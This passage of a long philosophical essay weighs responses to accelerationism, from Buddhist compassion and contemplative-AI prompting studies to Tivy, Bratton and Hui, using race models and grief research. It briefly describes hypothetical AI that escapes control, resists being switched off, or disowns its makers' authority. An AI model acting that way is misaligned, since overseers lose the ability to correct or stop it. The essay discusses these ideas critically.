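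Doctor and colleagues' best illustration of how the cone grows comes from cells. Some neighbouring cells share channels that connect their insides directly. When an injury sets off a burst of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads to its neighbours with nothing to mark whose injury it was, and they respond as if it were their own. The cells can cooperate without becoming less selfish because the self each one serves has become larger. Doctor and colleagues think that minds can grow in a similar way, if the sensors that track an agent's own stress begin to register the stress of others too. The bodhisattva's vow to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient life is the furthest extent of this growth.

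Land expects intelligence that improves itself to leave human concerns behind. This theory, if it is right, is a problem for his view, because it holds that a mind becomes more intelligent by caring about more things.

But a large goal need not be a kind one. Genghis Khan's plans covered far more of the earth than a village nurse's do, and a machine set on turning the galaxy into paperclips would have a bigger light cone than any human. Kindness also takes more than noticing other people's stress, which a good swindler does closely. It requires wanting to relieve that stress. "Care" in everyday English covers both attention and goodwill, and we can't tell whether an agent has goodwill by measuring how far its goals reach.

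### Telling a chatbot to be compassionate

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues tried to put these ideas into a working AI system in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), a preprint that also circulates as *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*. They worry, as accelerationists would recognise, that rules and monitoring imposed from outside will stop working once AI is more intelligent than all of humanity. So they want to give the AI good motives of its own before then. In effect, they think the control claim will become true but isn't true yet.

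They worry about an AI that gets stuck on a goal, like a climber so intent on the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured man. They propose four remedies. Mindfulness means the system monitors its own reasoning for signs of trouble. Emptiness means treating every belief and goal as provisional, and non-duality means seeing no ultimate line between oneself and others. Boundless care is the wish to relieve suffering wherever it occurs. Developers might one day build these into a model's architecture, write them into the principles it uses to criticise its own answers, or reward them during training. For a pilot study, the researchers put them in the prompt.

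GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, responded to a hundred harmful requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark under seven conditions. It then graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Instruction added to the request | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Reflecting on one's biases first | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

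Every instruction except emptiness produced a statistically significant gain, but the grading method makes these gains less impressive. The researchers told a model to be compassionate, then had the same model award marks for sounding compassionate. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the grade. If the overall score followed those weights, a 38-point rise on these three criteria would account for the whole fifteen-point gain, even if the answers were just as harmful as before.

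Some of the published examples fit this suspicion. When a student asked for help with cheating on a test, plain GPT-4o refused in one sentence. With the boundless care prompt it also refused, but it sympathised and suggested ways to use the remaining hours. The second answer is kinder but no safer. In another case the answers did differ in safety, because the plain model gave some advice on ruining a person's reputation and the contemplative version steered the user away from it. But none of the seven conditions was an ordinary, non-Buddhist instruction to think about harm before answering. The combined prompt includes a question of that kind, so it is hard to know how much the Buddhist content contributed.

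Laukkonen and colleagues also had the model play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The contemplative prompts raised cooperation by more than seven standard deviations, so the results with and without them hardly overlapped. But the prompts included the idea that harming others harms the whole, so this mostly shows that the model follows its prompt.

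Training might go deeper than prompting. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports the effects of further training a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,700 documents about compassion for animals. The model's score for power-seeking fell from 0.334 to 0.321, which could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Its willingness to accept correction and its resistance to manipulative prompts barely changed. The researchers found this reassuring because they were checking for harmful side effects. The result is a little disappointing for anyone who hopes that compassion will make an AI safe in general, although one small model can't settle the question.

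### Where the compassion comes from

Does compassion follow from accepting a world in constant change, or do these writers bring it in from somewhere else?

Buddhists have a serious argument that compassion follows from the absence of a fixed self. The eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva pointed out that I try to prevent my own pain because it hurts. If "I" is only a convenient name for a stream of changing events, then the fact that a pain is mine can't be what makes it worth preventing. I therefore have the same reason to prevent yours. Doctor and colleagues reason similarly when they say that a bodhisattva, who no longer sees one self as deserving special attention, feels for everyone the concern once felt for that self.

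This is a good argument against selfishness, but it only works on someone who already thinks pain matters. Someone who doesn't can agree that the self is an illusion and conclude that nobody's pain counts, including their own. Land comes close to this view. His picture of mankind as a temporary host sounds rather Buddhist, but he draws no compassion from it.

Laukkonen and colleagues write that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to make an AI benevolent, a problem they call "Cold Wisdom". This is why they add boundless care as a separate principle.

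Their mathematics has the same gap. They represent emptiness by a number, α, the power to which the system raises its prior beliefs before weighing new evidence. Suppose an AI starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its goal is right, then meets evidence that counts 3 to 1 against it. In ordinary reasoning, α is 1 and the AI still favours its goal by 3 to 1. If α is one half, the starting odds shrink to the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the evidence makes them even, leaving the AI unsure. That is welcome if its goal was to make paperclips, but the same α would weaken a commitment to protecting hospital patients just as much. In their formula for care, the well-being of others is a separate variable with its own weight, which someone has to decide to include.

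So compassion is added to the accelerationist premises, and much of the Buddhist tradition also treats it as something added. The philosopher Kamalaśīla, writing not long after Śāntideva, called compassion the root of the Buddha's teaching, and monks practise exercises to strengthen it. The bodhisattva can still be a model for living with acceleration. No fact about where technology is going could establish the case for kindness, but none could establish the endorsement claim either. Still, the accelerationist premises contribute less than the word "Dharmaccelerate" suggests. A bodhisattva would have made the same vow in a century when little changed, although acceleration does affect who is suffering and how quickly someone has to notice.

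### Does the calm serve the industry?

Gupta makes the harshest criticism of how the technology industry uses contemplation. He says meditation and yoga have become accelerants for capitalism. A company puts 5% of an ancient tradition into an app and sells it to an employee, who can then work harder for a chief executive like him. He argues that contemplation also absolves people, because a shopper who sees herself as playing her part in the wholeness of life needn't ask who sewed the shirt. In *McMindfulness* (2019), Ronald Purser, a management professor and Buddhist teacher, similarly argued that employers use meditation to make stress each worker's private problem.

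The agency that cut the translator's rate to a third could now send her a free subscription to a meditation app. The app might help her sleep, but it might also make her a little less likely to write to the person who set the rate.

Gupta replies that companies are at fault for leaving out the moral rules, which a student of traditional yoga has to master before learning the postures and breathing. Van Camp quotes a description of early Mahayana as a movement against the powers of its day, and adds that ignoring another person's suffering repeats the apathy of industrial capitalism. The actions of some Buddhists are a better answer. During the Vietnam War, the monk Thich Nhat Hanh trained young people to rebuild bombed villages, and he called this kind of practice "engaged Buddhism".

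Tricycle's *History of Buddhism and Activism* includes a less flattering story. A scholar recalls visiting a Tibetan refugee monastery in India over forty years ago, where many of the boys had large scabs on their shaved heads. He offered to pay for a doctor. The abbot said it wasn't necessary and asked whether he would like to contribute to a statue of Maitreya, the next Buddha, who is expected in about 5.67 billion years. Someone concerned for all beings throughout time can evidently overlook a child in the same building. Van Camp was right to insist on attention to the present, because the vow alone doesn't guarantee it.

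The AI researchers face a version of this problem. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that companies may call a product compassionate just to help their brand, which they call "carewashing", and suggest independent inspection like that used to certify organic food. They also imagine that a truly contemplative AI might care more about well-being than short-term profit, and might not regard itself as any company's property. A company seems unlikely to pay to certify an AI like that. The question is already practical in mental health, where a chatbot may soothe an overworked nurse without changing her shifts. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate and improve chatbots for this field.

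*Emptiness and Emerging AI* reports on a symposium that brought thirty AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners to a meditation centre in London. Several of Laukkonen's co-authors belong to the network behind it. One of the topics was whether Buddhist views of emptiness and interdependence could help people build safer AI. That question is worth asking, but it rests on the assumption that somebody will build the AI. The Indians who gave up English cloth, by contrast, had decided to stop buying from the mills rather than try to make them more compassionate.

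## Wolf Tivy: personal agency in place of human destiny

Wolf Tivy, editor-at-large of Palladium, an American magazine about the future of government, concedes more to Nick Land than most of Land's critics do. Tivy has followed the debate about advanced AI since 2011 and for a while sided with the people trying to make it safe. Land once politely called him a monkey socialist for saying that the economic system should go on serving human purposes. In *Make Yourself Human Again*, published in Palladium in November 2023, Tivy wrote that Land "was right about most of this" and that he himself had been wrong. He still didn't join the accelerationists. He advises people to stop worrying about where humanity is heading and to become more powerful in their own lives.

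### From extinction to ambition

The essay depends on a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do every kind of thinking people do and pursue its own goals. Three months earlier, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Tivy (2023) had argued that human beings hold their place in the world because nothing else matches their general intelligence. More intelligent machines could run the mines and factories themselves and wouldn't need to keep the air breathable. Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail, clearing up and trying again, but a machine cleverer than its engineers might not let them switch it off.

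From there, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI is probably possible, and if anyone builds it, it will probably end the human species.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a machine, and the economy rewards people for building it anyway.
3. Humanism, which makes human value and human agency the basis of everything else, has no answer to this. Humanists either despair and try to stop the machines, or lose faith in people and side with the machines.
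4. Both groups stake everything on an outcome they can't affect.
5. An outcome you can't affect gives you no guidance about what to do.
6. The part of humanism worth saving is people's ability to judge and act for themselves. No machine has taken it from them yet, but they give it up when they come to believe that only the machine's actions matter.
7. So people should build up their own power to act, in whatever domain they have, and leave the long-term destiny of the species as "a problem for the divine".

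Tivy thinks doom and acceleration are so closely related that one person can hold both views. His typical "doomer accelerationist" works at a big AI lab, expects the work to kill everyone, and carries on because they can't think of anything else to do. He also describes a startup founder who claimed to be defending human interests against the machine, but had put algorithms in charge of important decisions because he didn't trust people. Tivy has met many young people who are giving up on having a family to contribute to technological growth or to making AI safe.

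Tivy's argument turns at steps 4 and 5. In *Make Yourself Human Again*, a talk with the same title as the essay, Tivy (2024) told an audience of Mormon transhumanists that acceleration may well be God's opinion, but that it doesn't follow that he, Tivy, should do it. He rejects the endorsement claim but does not reject Land's other claims.

Step 4 is the weak one, because "they can't affect" could mean that no individual can affect the outcome alone or that people can't affect it together. Voters decide elections together, even though a single voter almost never does. Tivy went back and forth on this. He ended his August essay by telling readers they face a "hard political choice" between replacing humanity and stopping AGI. In December, in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), he wrote that it "may be quite prudent" to slow the growth of computing power. But in the November essay he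 left the outcome to the divine, and in the 2024 talk he said that our doom is beyond our control.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. Most people have very little influence over AGI, and someone who spends ten years anxiously watching it mostly wastes that time.

### Turning Land against his followers

Tivy's cleverest point comes from Land's essay "Will-to-Think". Writers on AI safety like to imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses, since he doesn't want anyone to die. Land changes the pill so that it makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks Gandhi has to take this pill, because refusing means trusting something above intelligence. A reader discussing the passage under *Book Review Xenosystems*, a review of Land's collected blog posts, pointed out that Gandhi could instead look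 for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change what he cares about.

Land also asks whether a mind that holds itself back could ever outperform one that keeps escalating its own intelligence. Tivy accepts the question but asks how big the "self" in it can be. A programmer who gives up sleep, money and children for the sake of intelligence in general is serving something that gives her nothing in return, not escalating her own intelligence. By Land's own Darwinian standards, someone who looks after their own interests will overtake her. Tivy concludes that life works by dividing itself into selfish units small enough to act.

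This argument works well against the devotees of e/acc, but its biology is one-sided. Life also advances when small units combine, as cells did to form bodies. The entrepreneurs Tivy admires depend on companies whose employees work towards somebody else's plan.

### A computer for a killer

Tivy had been thinking about how to make computers more humane, but all his ideas felt more like Duplo than a table saw. He then asked himself how he would design an operating system for a killer superintelligent AI, and realised he wanted that computer for himself. It would leave out the reassuring messages and simplified menus, show its user as much information and as many choices as possible, and put very little between a decision and its execution.

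Tivy concludes that "killer AI" represents powers that people have forbidden themselves. In his view, we design for a "human" who needs protection and guidance, and imagine that only a machine could be bold, far-sighted and hard to control. He therefore tells his readers to become the "unsafe superintelligence" they fear, "even if only in your own small domain."

This is convincing as a complaint about software, but it explains less about the fear of AI. People are afraid that a superintelligence's goals will be incompatible with their survival, not just that it will be capable. Tivy himself argued this in August, and a better operating system doesn't change it. Someone who follows Tivy's advice may also endanger everyone else, whereas a table saw is mostly dangerous to its user.

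### Two developers

Suppose two equally able companies are competing to build AGI, and each can either race or hold back and take every precaution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for such contests, though it was meant for rival states. Winning safely is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, which takes 100 points from each company. With one plausible setting of the formula, racing against a company that holds back raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The table gives each company's average points, with A's first.

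| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| A races | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

When only A races, for example, it wins 82% of the time. Each win is worth 70 points (85 for the prize minus 15 for the risk), so A averages about 57. Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both race and get 28 points each instead of the 50 each they would get if neither raced.

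If both founders followed the advice in Tivy's essay to pursue their own visions without regard to the global consequences, they would race, and the competition that Land described would continue. Tivy anticipates this. He writes that ambitious people may drive everyone else to desperation and bring about human extinction, which he calls "part of the game."

The advice can even start a race that self-interest would have prevented. Suppose each company would lose 300 points in an escape. Racing alone would then be worth only 33, so two companies that trust each other will both hold back. But in his 2024 talk Tivy said that "our own doom is actually beyond the scope of our concern". A founder who takes this literally will ignore the 300-point loss, and racing alone will seem to be worth 69.

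Most readers aren't founders, and a carpenter who follows Tivy's advice is unlikely to hurt anyone. But Tivy makes no exception for the few people whose ambition is to build the machine, and more of them would make things worse. *Racing to the precipice*, the paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that introduced this kind of model, found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger.

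One experiment also raises some doubt about how much personal agency survives in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. A rival's last move predicted what players chose, while their own attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not. Players who fell behind tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the experiment should be repeated. Still, the players were to a large extent reacting to each other, which doesn't look much like Tivy's agents pursuing "unique visions".

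### Was restraint ever on offer?

Tivy could reply that the two companies were never going to get their 50 points each, because somebody would have to make them hold back, and such collective projects have failed by their own standards.

Tivy gives his reasons in his December essay. He thinks AI safety ultimately depends on building a friendly "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single power that controls the world, to stop anybody from building an unfriendly one. For about twenty years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a way to design an agent whose values would provably stay the same. It didn't find one, and announced a strategy of "death with dignity".

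Tivy thinks the problem goes beyond AI. A power that succeeds changes the world until its founding values no longer fit, as he believes has happened to liberty in America. Its armies, cities and industries have different interests, and once it has no outside enemy, nothing makes them cooperate. He concludes that any group that tries to govern AI on everyone's behalf will either break up or end up serving some faction.

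That is a strong case against trying to settle the future for good. Tivy also cites Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency, but the theorem doesn't show that institutions can't hold together. An agreement between two companies to spend another year on testing only has to last a year, and it doesn't require a world government with eternal values. In the same essay, Tivy says that slower growth would give people time to adapt and would be better even if it still ended in extinction. But slowing the growth of computing power takes collective action, and nobody can do it by becoming more powerful in their own small domain.

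Restraint may not always need an enforcer either. With the same settings, the formula from Roussel and colleagues makes racing the better choice regardless of what the other company does only if the loss from an escape is below about 160 points. Between about 160 and 890 points, each company prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and above that it holds back regardless. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might attack before it was finished, and losing control of it would be catastrophic, so both sides do better by holding back. The obstacle is a lack of trust. Real governments and companies may not see the risks this way, but two leaders who had both taken Tivy's advice would find it harder to trust each other.

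### People who can't become dangerous

The essay succeeds in giving people something worth doing. Someone who builds a good workshop or brings up a family has still done so even if machines take over in 2040, and Tivy is right that nobody needs to know how the future will turn out before starting. This goes further than anti-praxis, which left people free to act but offered less guidance on what to become.

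Tivy's view also mostly keeps people focused on the present, since he has no patience with those who live vicariously through a machine god. He lapses once, when he says that if a superior species does replace us, we should put up enough of a fight to "prove ourselves worthy of remembrance". This makes the value of a life depend partly on what our successors think of it. "Your own small domain" can also become a private retreat that excludes the neighbours.

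The essay is weakest on care for others. Tivy complains that society treats people as "moral patients", a philosopher's term for beings whose interests count whether or not they can act for themselves. He considers this an insult to capable adults. But everyone depends on others at the start of life, and many people do again at the end. A man with advanced dementia can't increase his agency, and for now neither can his daughter, who works nights and looks after him during the day.

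The translator who lost her trade is a less extreme case. Tivy would tell her to stop correcting machine drafts for a third of her old rate and use the same software to set up on her own. That might work, and it's more active advice than recommending a meditation app. It works less well as advice to every translator at once. They could all gain more power to make things, but part of what she would gain is an advantage over other translators, which they can't all have.

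Tivy's view of history makes this worse. In August he wrote that classes without the power to enforce their position "always get phased out over time". He was explaining why humans won't keep control of superior machines, but the same rule would apply to pensioners in a society of ambitious individuals. Most societies protect such people through laws, pensions and a general sense of obligation. These are collective projects, and in his talk he told his listeners to cast off the "moral strictures" meant to control them.

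Tivy doesn't discourage powerful people from looking after others, and he even describes a kind of love that doesn't depend on power. At the end of the December essay, he writes that all we can do is love our children and hope that they will love us back, and he adds that his own are human. He doesn't ask a newborn, who is about as powerless as a person can be, to earn its place, but he doesn't say whether anyone owes the same to the man with dementia.

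## Benjamin Bratton and Yuk Hui: AI without a story of the end

Tivy left the destiny of the species to God, but Benjamin Bratton and Yuk Hui, two philosophers of technology, doubt that history has a final destination. Both think that salvation by machine and doom by machine are versions of the same story, and they want people to stop telling it. But Bratton sees AI as part of a single process that the planet has been going through for billions of years, while Hui thinks technology has had several histories and could have several futures.

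### Grieving for a belief

In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, a 2024 essay in Noema magazine, Benjamin Bratton calls AI a "Copernican trauma" because it shows that intelligence, and perhaps even mind, is not unique to human beings. He adds it to the three wounds that Sigmund Freud thought modern science had inflicted on human pride. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put people among the animals, and Freud's own psychoanalysis suggested that people don't fully know their own minds.

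Bratton thinks people mourn a lost belief much as they mourn a person, so he sorts Western reactions to AI into the five stages of grief that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969.

| Stage | Typical claim | Whom Bratton puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | AI is only statistics, or can't be intelligent without a body | Critics who build on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus; the researchers who compared language models to parrots; the deep-learning sceptic Gary Marcus |
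| Anger | AI is a threat that people must resist | The writer Douglas Rushkoff; a crowd that burned a driverless car in San Francisco; religious reactionaries and parts of the left |
| Bargaining | Laws, ethics and human values can keep AI under control | The US Congress; Stanford's institute for "human-centered" AI; the alignment project |
| Depression | Catastrophe is coming, and it may be too late | AI "doomers"; in a different form, The Atlantic and the RAND think tank |
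| Acceptance | Something like AI was always going to appear | Nobody by name |

Bratton's best argument is that governments could control nuclear weapons by treaty because everyone understood what the weapons did. Nobody knows yet what AI will do, or even quite what it is, so laws about it will have effects that nobody intended. That is a good reason to write the laws carefully and revise them often, but it is also a reason to go slowly with the technology, which Bratton doesn't consider.

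Acceptance is the view that politics has no more control over the evolution of machine intelligence than over that of natural intelligence, and it requires people to do very little. If somebody was always going to invent AI, nobody is to blame for it and nobody could have chosen otherwise. Bratton understands why this is a relief, but he distrusts it and writes that acceptance is "in a rush to abdicate".

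Bratton calls his own, sixth position "Non-Grief". He argues that some kind of AI was probably coming, but the kind we have now is neither inevitable nor the kind we will end up with. He therefore thinks people should stop treating today's systems as fate and work out better ideas of what life, technology and intelligence are.

He had sketched this work in an earlier talk, "After Alignment", which Antikythera, the research programme he directs, has put online. Alignment usually means making AI fit human values. Bratton wants culture to adjust to what AI reveals as well, as it once adjusted to what telescopes revealed. He mentions research on how AI systems detect edges in images, which led scientists to a similar, previously unidentified mechanism in the human brain.

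In the talk he also mocks the open letters that asked for a pause in AI development. He says there is no "Red Pause Button" and no "Them" to petition. This comes close to claiming that nobody can steer the process. Yet he also calls it essential that human intelligence orient AI towards a viable future for the planet. He doesn't say who would do this if governments can't.

### An argument treated as a symptom

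Calling a claim "denial" doesn't show that it is false. If Marcus says that a certain kind of AI will never reason reliably, people can test whether it does. His motives may be interesting, but they don't affect whether he is right. Bratton lists claims like this under the heading "symptomatic statements", which treats them as signs of denial instead of arguments to answer.

Bratton is aware of the danger. He says that his scheme is "mere typology", not a psychological diagnosis, and that every stage contains some truth. He also answers critics with arguments. When they say that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, he replies that people make it out of minerals, which makes it artificial, and that it predicts things and pursues goals, which is a large part of what "intelligent" means. But this reply doesn't depend on his account of grief.

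A critic could likewise call Bratton's calm a defence mechanism, the comfort of siding with the winner, and point out that he belongs to a research team at Google. That wouldn't tell us whether he is right either.

The metaphor also assumes that people can no longer influence where AI goes, which Bratton needs to prove. People grieve over a loss that has happened or certainly will. Bargaining counts as a stage of grief because the illness is terminal and there is nobody to bargain with. A patient with a treatable illness who discusses the risks and date of an operation with her surgeon is being sensible. Which patient a lawmaker resembles depends on whether people can still influence where AI goes.

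Many people are angry about AI for reasons other than a lost belief in the uniqueness of the human mind. A translator whose agencies cut her rate to a third is angry about the pay cut, and may never have had an opinion about whether the mind is unique.

### What grief researchers found

The stages always had weak support. Avis, Stroebe and Schut (2021) point out in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* that Kübler-Ross based them on interviews with people who were dying, not people who had lost someone.

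The best-known test is by Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief*. They rated disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance in 233 bereaved people in Connecticut, from one month to two years after the death. Acceptance was the most common response throughout, although the theory predicts that disbelief dominates at first. Yearning was the most common painful response.

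The expected order appeared only after the researchers rescaled the results to compare when each feeling peaked, regardless of how common it was. Disbelief was then highest at one month, yearning at four, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance kept rising. Dana-Farber's press release, *Study confirms normal patterns of grief, highlights yearning*, presented this as confirmation of stage theory. That seems generous, since the peaks can come in the expected order even if most people accept the death from the first month. The study also measured yearning but not bargaining, so it provides no evidence about the stage where Bratton puts most AI policy.

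Holland and Neimeyer (2010), in *An examination of stage theory of grief*, tried to extend the result with 614 bereaved young adults, 173 of whom had lost someone to a violent death. They found only limited support for stages. Whether people had made sense of the loss predicted their grief much better than how long ago it had happened.

Stroebe, Schut and Boerner (2017), in *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals*, reviewed the stage theory of grief and concluded that everyone should discard it, including the bereaved. They were most disturbed by the harm it can do to people who don't go through the stages and are told, in effect, that they are grieving wrongly. Kübler-Ross herself had written late in life that not everyone goes through all the stages or experiences them in order. Venuleo, Rollo and Nogueira (2026), in *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People’s Needs*, surveyed 233 people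 in Italy and found that most still believed grief is linear.

Bratton can reply that he never claimed an order either. That is fair, since sorting opinions into five categories doesn't require evidence about how people grieve. But without an order, the word "stages" is only rhetorical. It suggests that the critics are partway through a process and that people who accept AI are further along. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* attributes the popularity of the five stages to people's wish for life to be a progression. That makes them an odd choice for an essay that calls eschatology, the doctrine of how everything ends, "useless".

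### Bratton starts to bargain

Two years after the grief essay, Bratton co-wrote a paper about what to build. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue against the singularity, the idea that a single machine mind will improve itself until it is godlike. They think intelligence has always grown by becoming more social. Language let people pass on what they knew, and writing let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy he was helping to run, but the system he belonged to managed it anyway.

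Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside current AI. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 get better at hard problems by simulating a debate between several points of view in their reasoning, although nobody trained them to do so. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, a future they call "neither utopian nor dystopian" but evolutionary.

Many minds aren't automatically safer than one, though. The runaway process Land described was a market rather than a single mind, and progress could run away in a society of agents just as it could in a lone machine. And a debate inside one company's model still belongs to that company.

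Their remedy is more persuasive than their forecast. They want "institutional alignment", in which rules attached to roles keep agents in check, just as a court can function whoever the judge is. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional. Humans would stay involved throughout. This is sensible, but it looks a lot like what Bratton had called bargaining, because somebody has to pass the law that lets the labour department see the algorithm.

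His tone has also become more optimistic. In 2024 he described non-grief as neither optimistic nor pessimistic. Antikythera's *The Singularity Will Not Be Singular*, which announces a talk he gave in San Francisco in March 2026, introduces "diffusionism", the view that cheap and widespread general intelligence will be "overwhelmingly positive, yet disruptive".

### Where hope and dread come from

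Hui studied computer engineering in Hong Kong before he became a philosopher, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Yuk Hui Publishes New Book Kant Machine*, and he now teaches in Rotterdam. Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, starts with the philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that modern theories of history are religious ones in secular form. In the Jewish and Christian picture, time runs in one direction towards a final purpose. Hui finds this picture in talk about AI. Transhumanists expect machines to lift humanity into something higher, pessimists expect ruin, and the two "meet in their projection of an apocalyptic end". (Believers in the original story needn't accept the transhumanist one, and Pope Leo XIV doesn't.)

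Neither a diagnosis of an idea nor an account of its ancestry refutes it. A forecast that AI will kill everyone could resemble the Book of Revelation and still be correct. Hui also cites Löwith's critic Hans Blumenberg, who argued that modern ideas are more than theology in disguise. Hui uses Blumenberg to argue that religious imagery hides what is new about AI, but a researcher who worries about extinction could also use Blumenberg to defend that worry.

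Hui's stronger point is that predicting replacement helps to bring it about. The technology industry keeps announcing that some job will disappear. Workers panic, and universities train more people to build the software that will replace them. Hui compares this to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's account of an alcoholic, for whom each drink is a reason to have the next. Hui accepts that the process feeds on itself, but he thinks it depends partly on people's beliefs, which they can change. He doesn't promise that they will. Bateson's alcoholic may stop only after a disaster, if he is lucky enough to survive it.

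He wants people to stop treating machines as imitation humans and start treating them as prostheses, which extend what their users can do. He doesn't propose a pause in AI development. He notes that trains, cars and aeroplanes once frightened people, and that few now fear losing control of them. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where he insists that today's machines are unlike clockwork because they use feedback to correct themselves, the very difference that worries people like Tivy.

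### One process or several

In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) describes globalisation as a largely one-sided process in which trade and technology turned one region's worldview into the world's. He thinks a culture's tools put into practice its ideas about nature and how to live. On this view there are "multiple cosmotechnics", as CCCB Lab's introduction to an interview with him puts it, rather than technology in general.

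One of Hui's examples, in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), is the Daoist story of the butcher Pao Ding, whose knife is still sharp after nineteen years because he guides it through the gaps between an ox's joints and never hacks. Pao Ding cares about following the way things are, so a machine that cut up oxen faster would not give him what he values.

Bratton ends "After Alignment" with the opposite view, that people should create new cultures that fit what science has found, because every tradition grew out of the same physical planet. He says astrophysicists use "cosmology" to mean black holes and the Big Bang, while anthropologists use it to mean the ways different peoples imagine the universe. He disagrees with scholars who want to hold the first accountable to the second.

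Bratton does recognise some variety. In *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation's Next Phase*, an extract from the tenth-anniversary edition of his book *The Stack*, he describes computing as splitting into Chinese, American, Indian and European systems. Hui would probably think these systems share one design and differ only in who owns them.

The history of writing suggests that Bratton and Hui are each partly right. Bratton asks whether something like writing was bound to appear once people could think abstractly, and the evidence favours him, since people invented it independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. But the Sumerians first used it for accounts, while the oldest substantial Chinese texts are divination records carved on bone and shell. Something like AI may also have been bound to appear, but that would still leave open who owns it, what it is for and what people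 let it decide, which is most of what Bratton and Hui argue about.

Hui's argument is harder to apply to the present, because nobody is now developing AI in isolation. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, he says that Silicon Valley and China both stepped up their AI ambitions in 2017, and he regards the race as hubris. Several kinds of AI will exist only if people build them deliberately, but Hui gives a much clearer account of why they should than of what such an AI would look like.

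It is also unclear who would speak for each culture. In *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, a review of Hui's 2024 book, Tan finds that problems of sovereignty persist in Hui's approach. A government could defend a censored chatbot as its nation's own path, even though the people it censors also belong to that nation. Hui partly answers this when he says in the interview that norms differ even within a single country.

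He also concludes from those differences that aligning AI with human norms is the wrong goal. In *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026) asks, among other things, whether a machine can be moral. Kant thought morality required giving oneself laws on the basis of reason. Hui argues that a machine can't do this, because it always follows rules that somebody else imposed. People therefore can't, in his view, hand over their judgement to it, whether it is a weapon that selects targets or a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear.

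Antikythera dismisses this sort of question. Its research page compares asking whether AI can think by Kant's standards to asking whether a creature discovered in the New World is an animal by Aristotle's definition. The argument is that new evidence should change the category. This is a good reply about thinking, but it doesn't deal well with responsibility, because redefining judgement doesn't help survivors work out whom to hold to account when a weapon destroys the wrong house.

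### What they offer the translator

Acceptance would let the translator believe that nobody is to blame, which might comfort her briefly. Non-grief gives philosophers and designers plenty to do, and the 2026 paper gives officials institutions to build, but neither gives her anything to do herself. Hui would want her to have software that makes her a better translator rather than a cheaper corrector. She can look for it, but the agencies that pay her choose the software for their work. Both philosophers therefore need people to act together, which means giving up the strong version of the control claim. Hui does this openly, while Bratton does it in his proposals but denies it in his theory.

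The large scale of Bratton's thinking weakens his treatment of care for others. He imagines that AI might make people so prosperous that billions are never born, and remarks that utopia or dystopia is "in the eye of the beholder". He admires the scientist James Lovelock, who was dying when he wrote that he was content for non-biological intelligence to take over from ours. Bratton insists that this doesn't make humans irrelevant or replaceable, but on a timescale of billions of years it is hard to see a problem like one woman's rent. His proposal to audit hiring algorithms helps particular people more than the philosophy behind it does.

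Hui does write about the badly paid workers in developing countries who mark AI systems' answers as right or wrong, and he faults Marxist critics for overlooking them. But he doesn't explain why a technology rooted in a culture would be humane, when cruel practices such as foot-binding were also rooted in a culture.

Neither Bratton nor Hui treats the present as a lead-up to the end of history. Bratton is a little less consistent about this when he judges today's debate by how foolish it will look in the near future, since he can't know what people will think then. Hui stays closer to the present, because a tool that helps people do what they already care about is worth having now, whatever comes later.

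## Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration: choosing the direction of progress

Hui wanted more than one kind of technology but said little about what to build. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes specific technologies, from air filters and open-source vaccines to software that spots scams. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect and hold back a few that threaten everyone, instead of leaving the choice to the market. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

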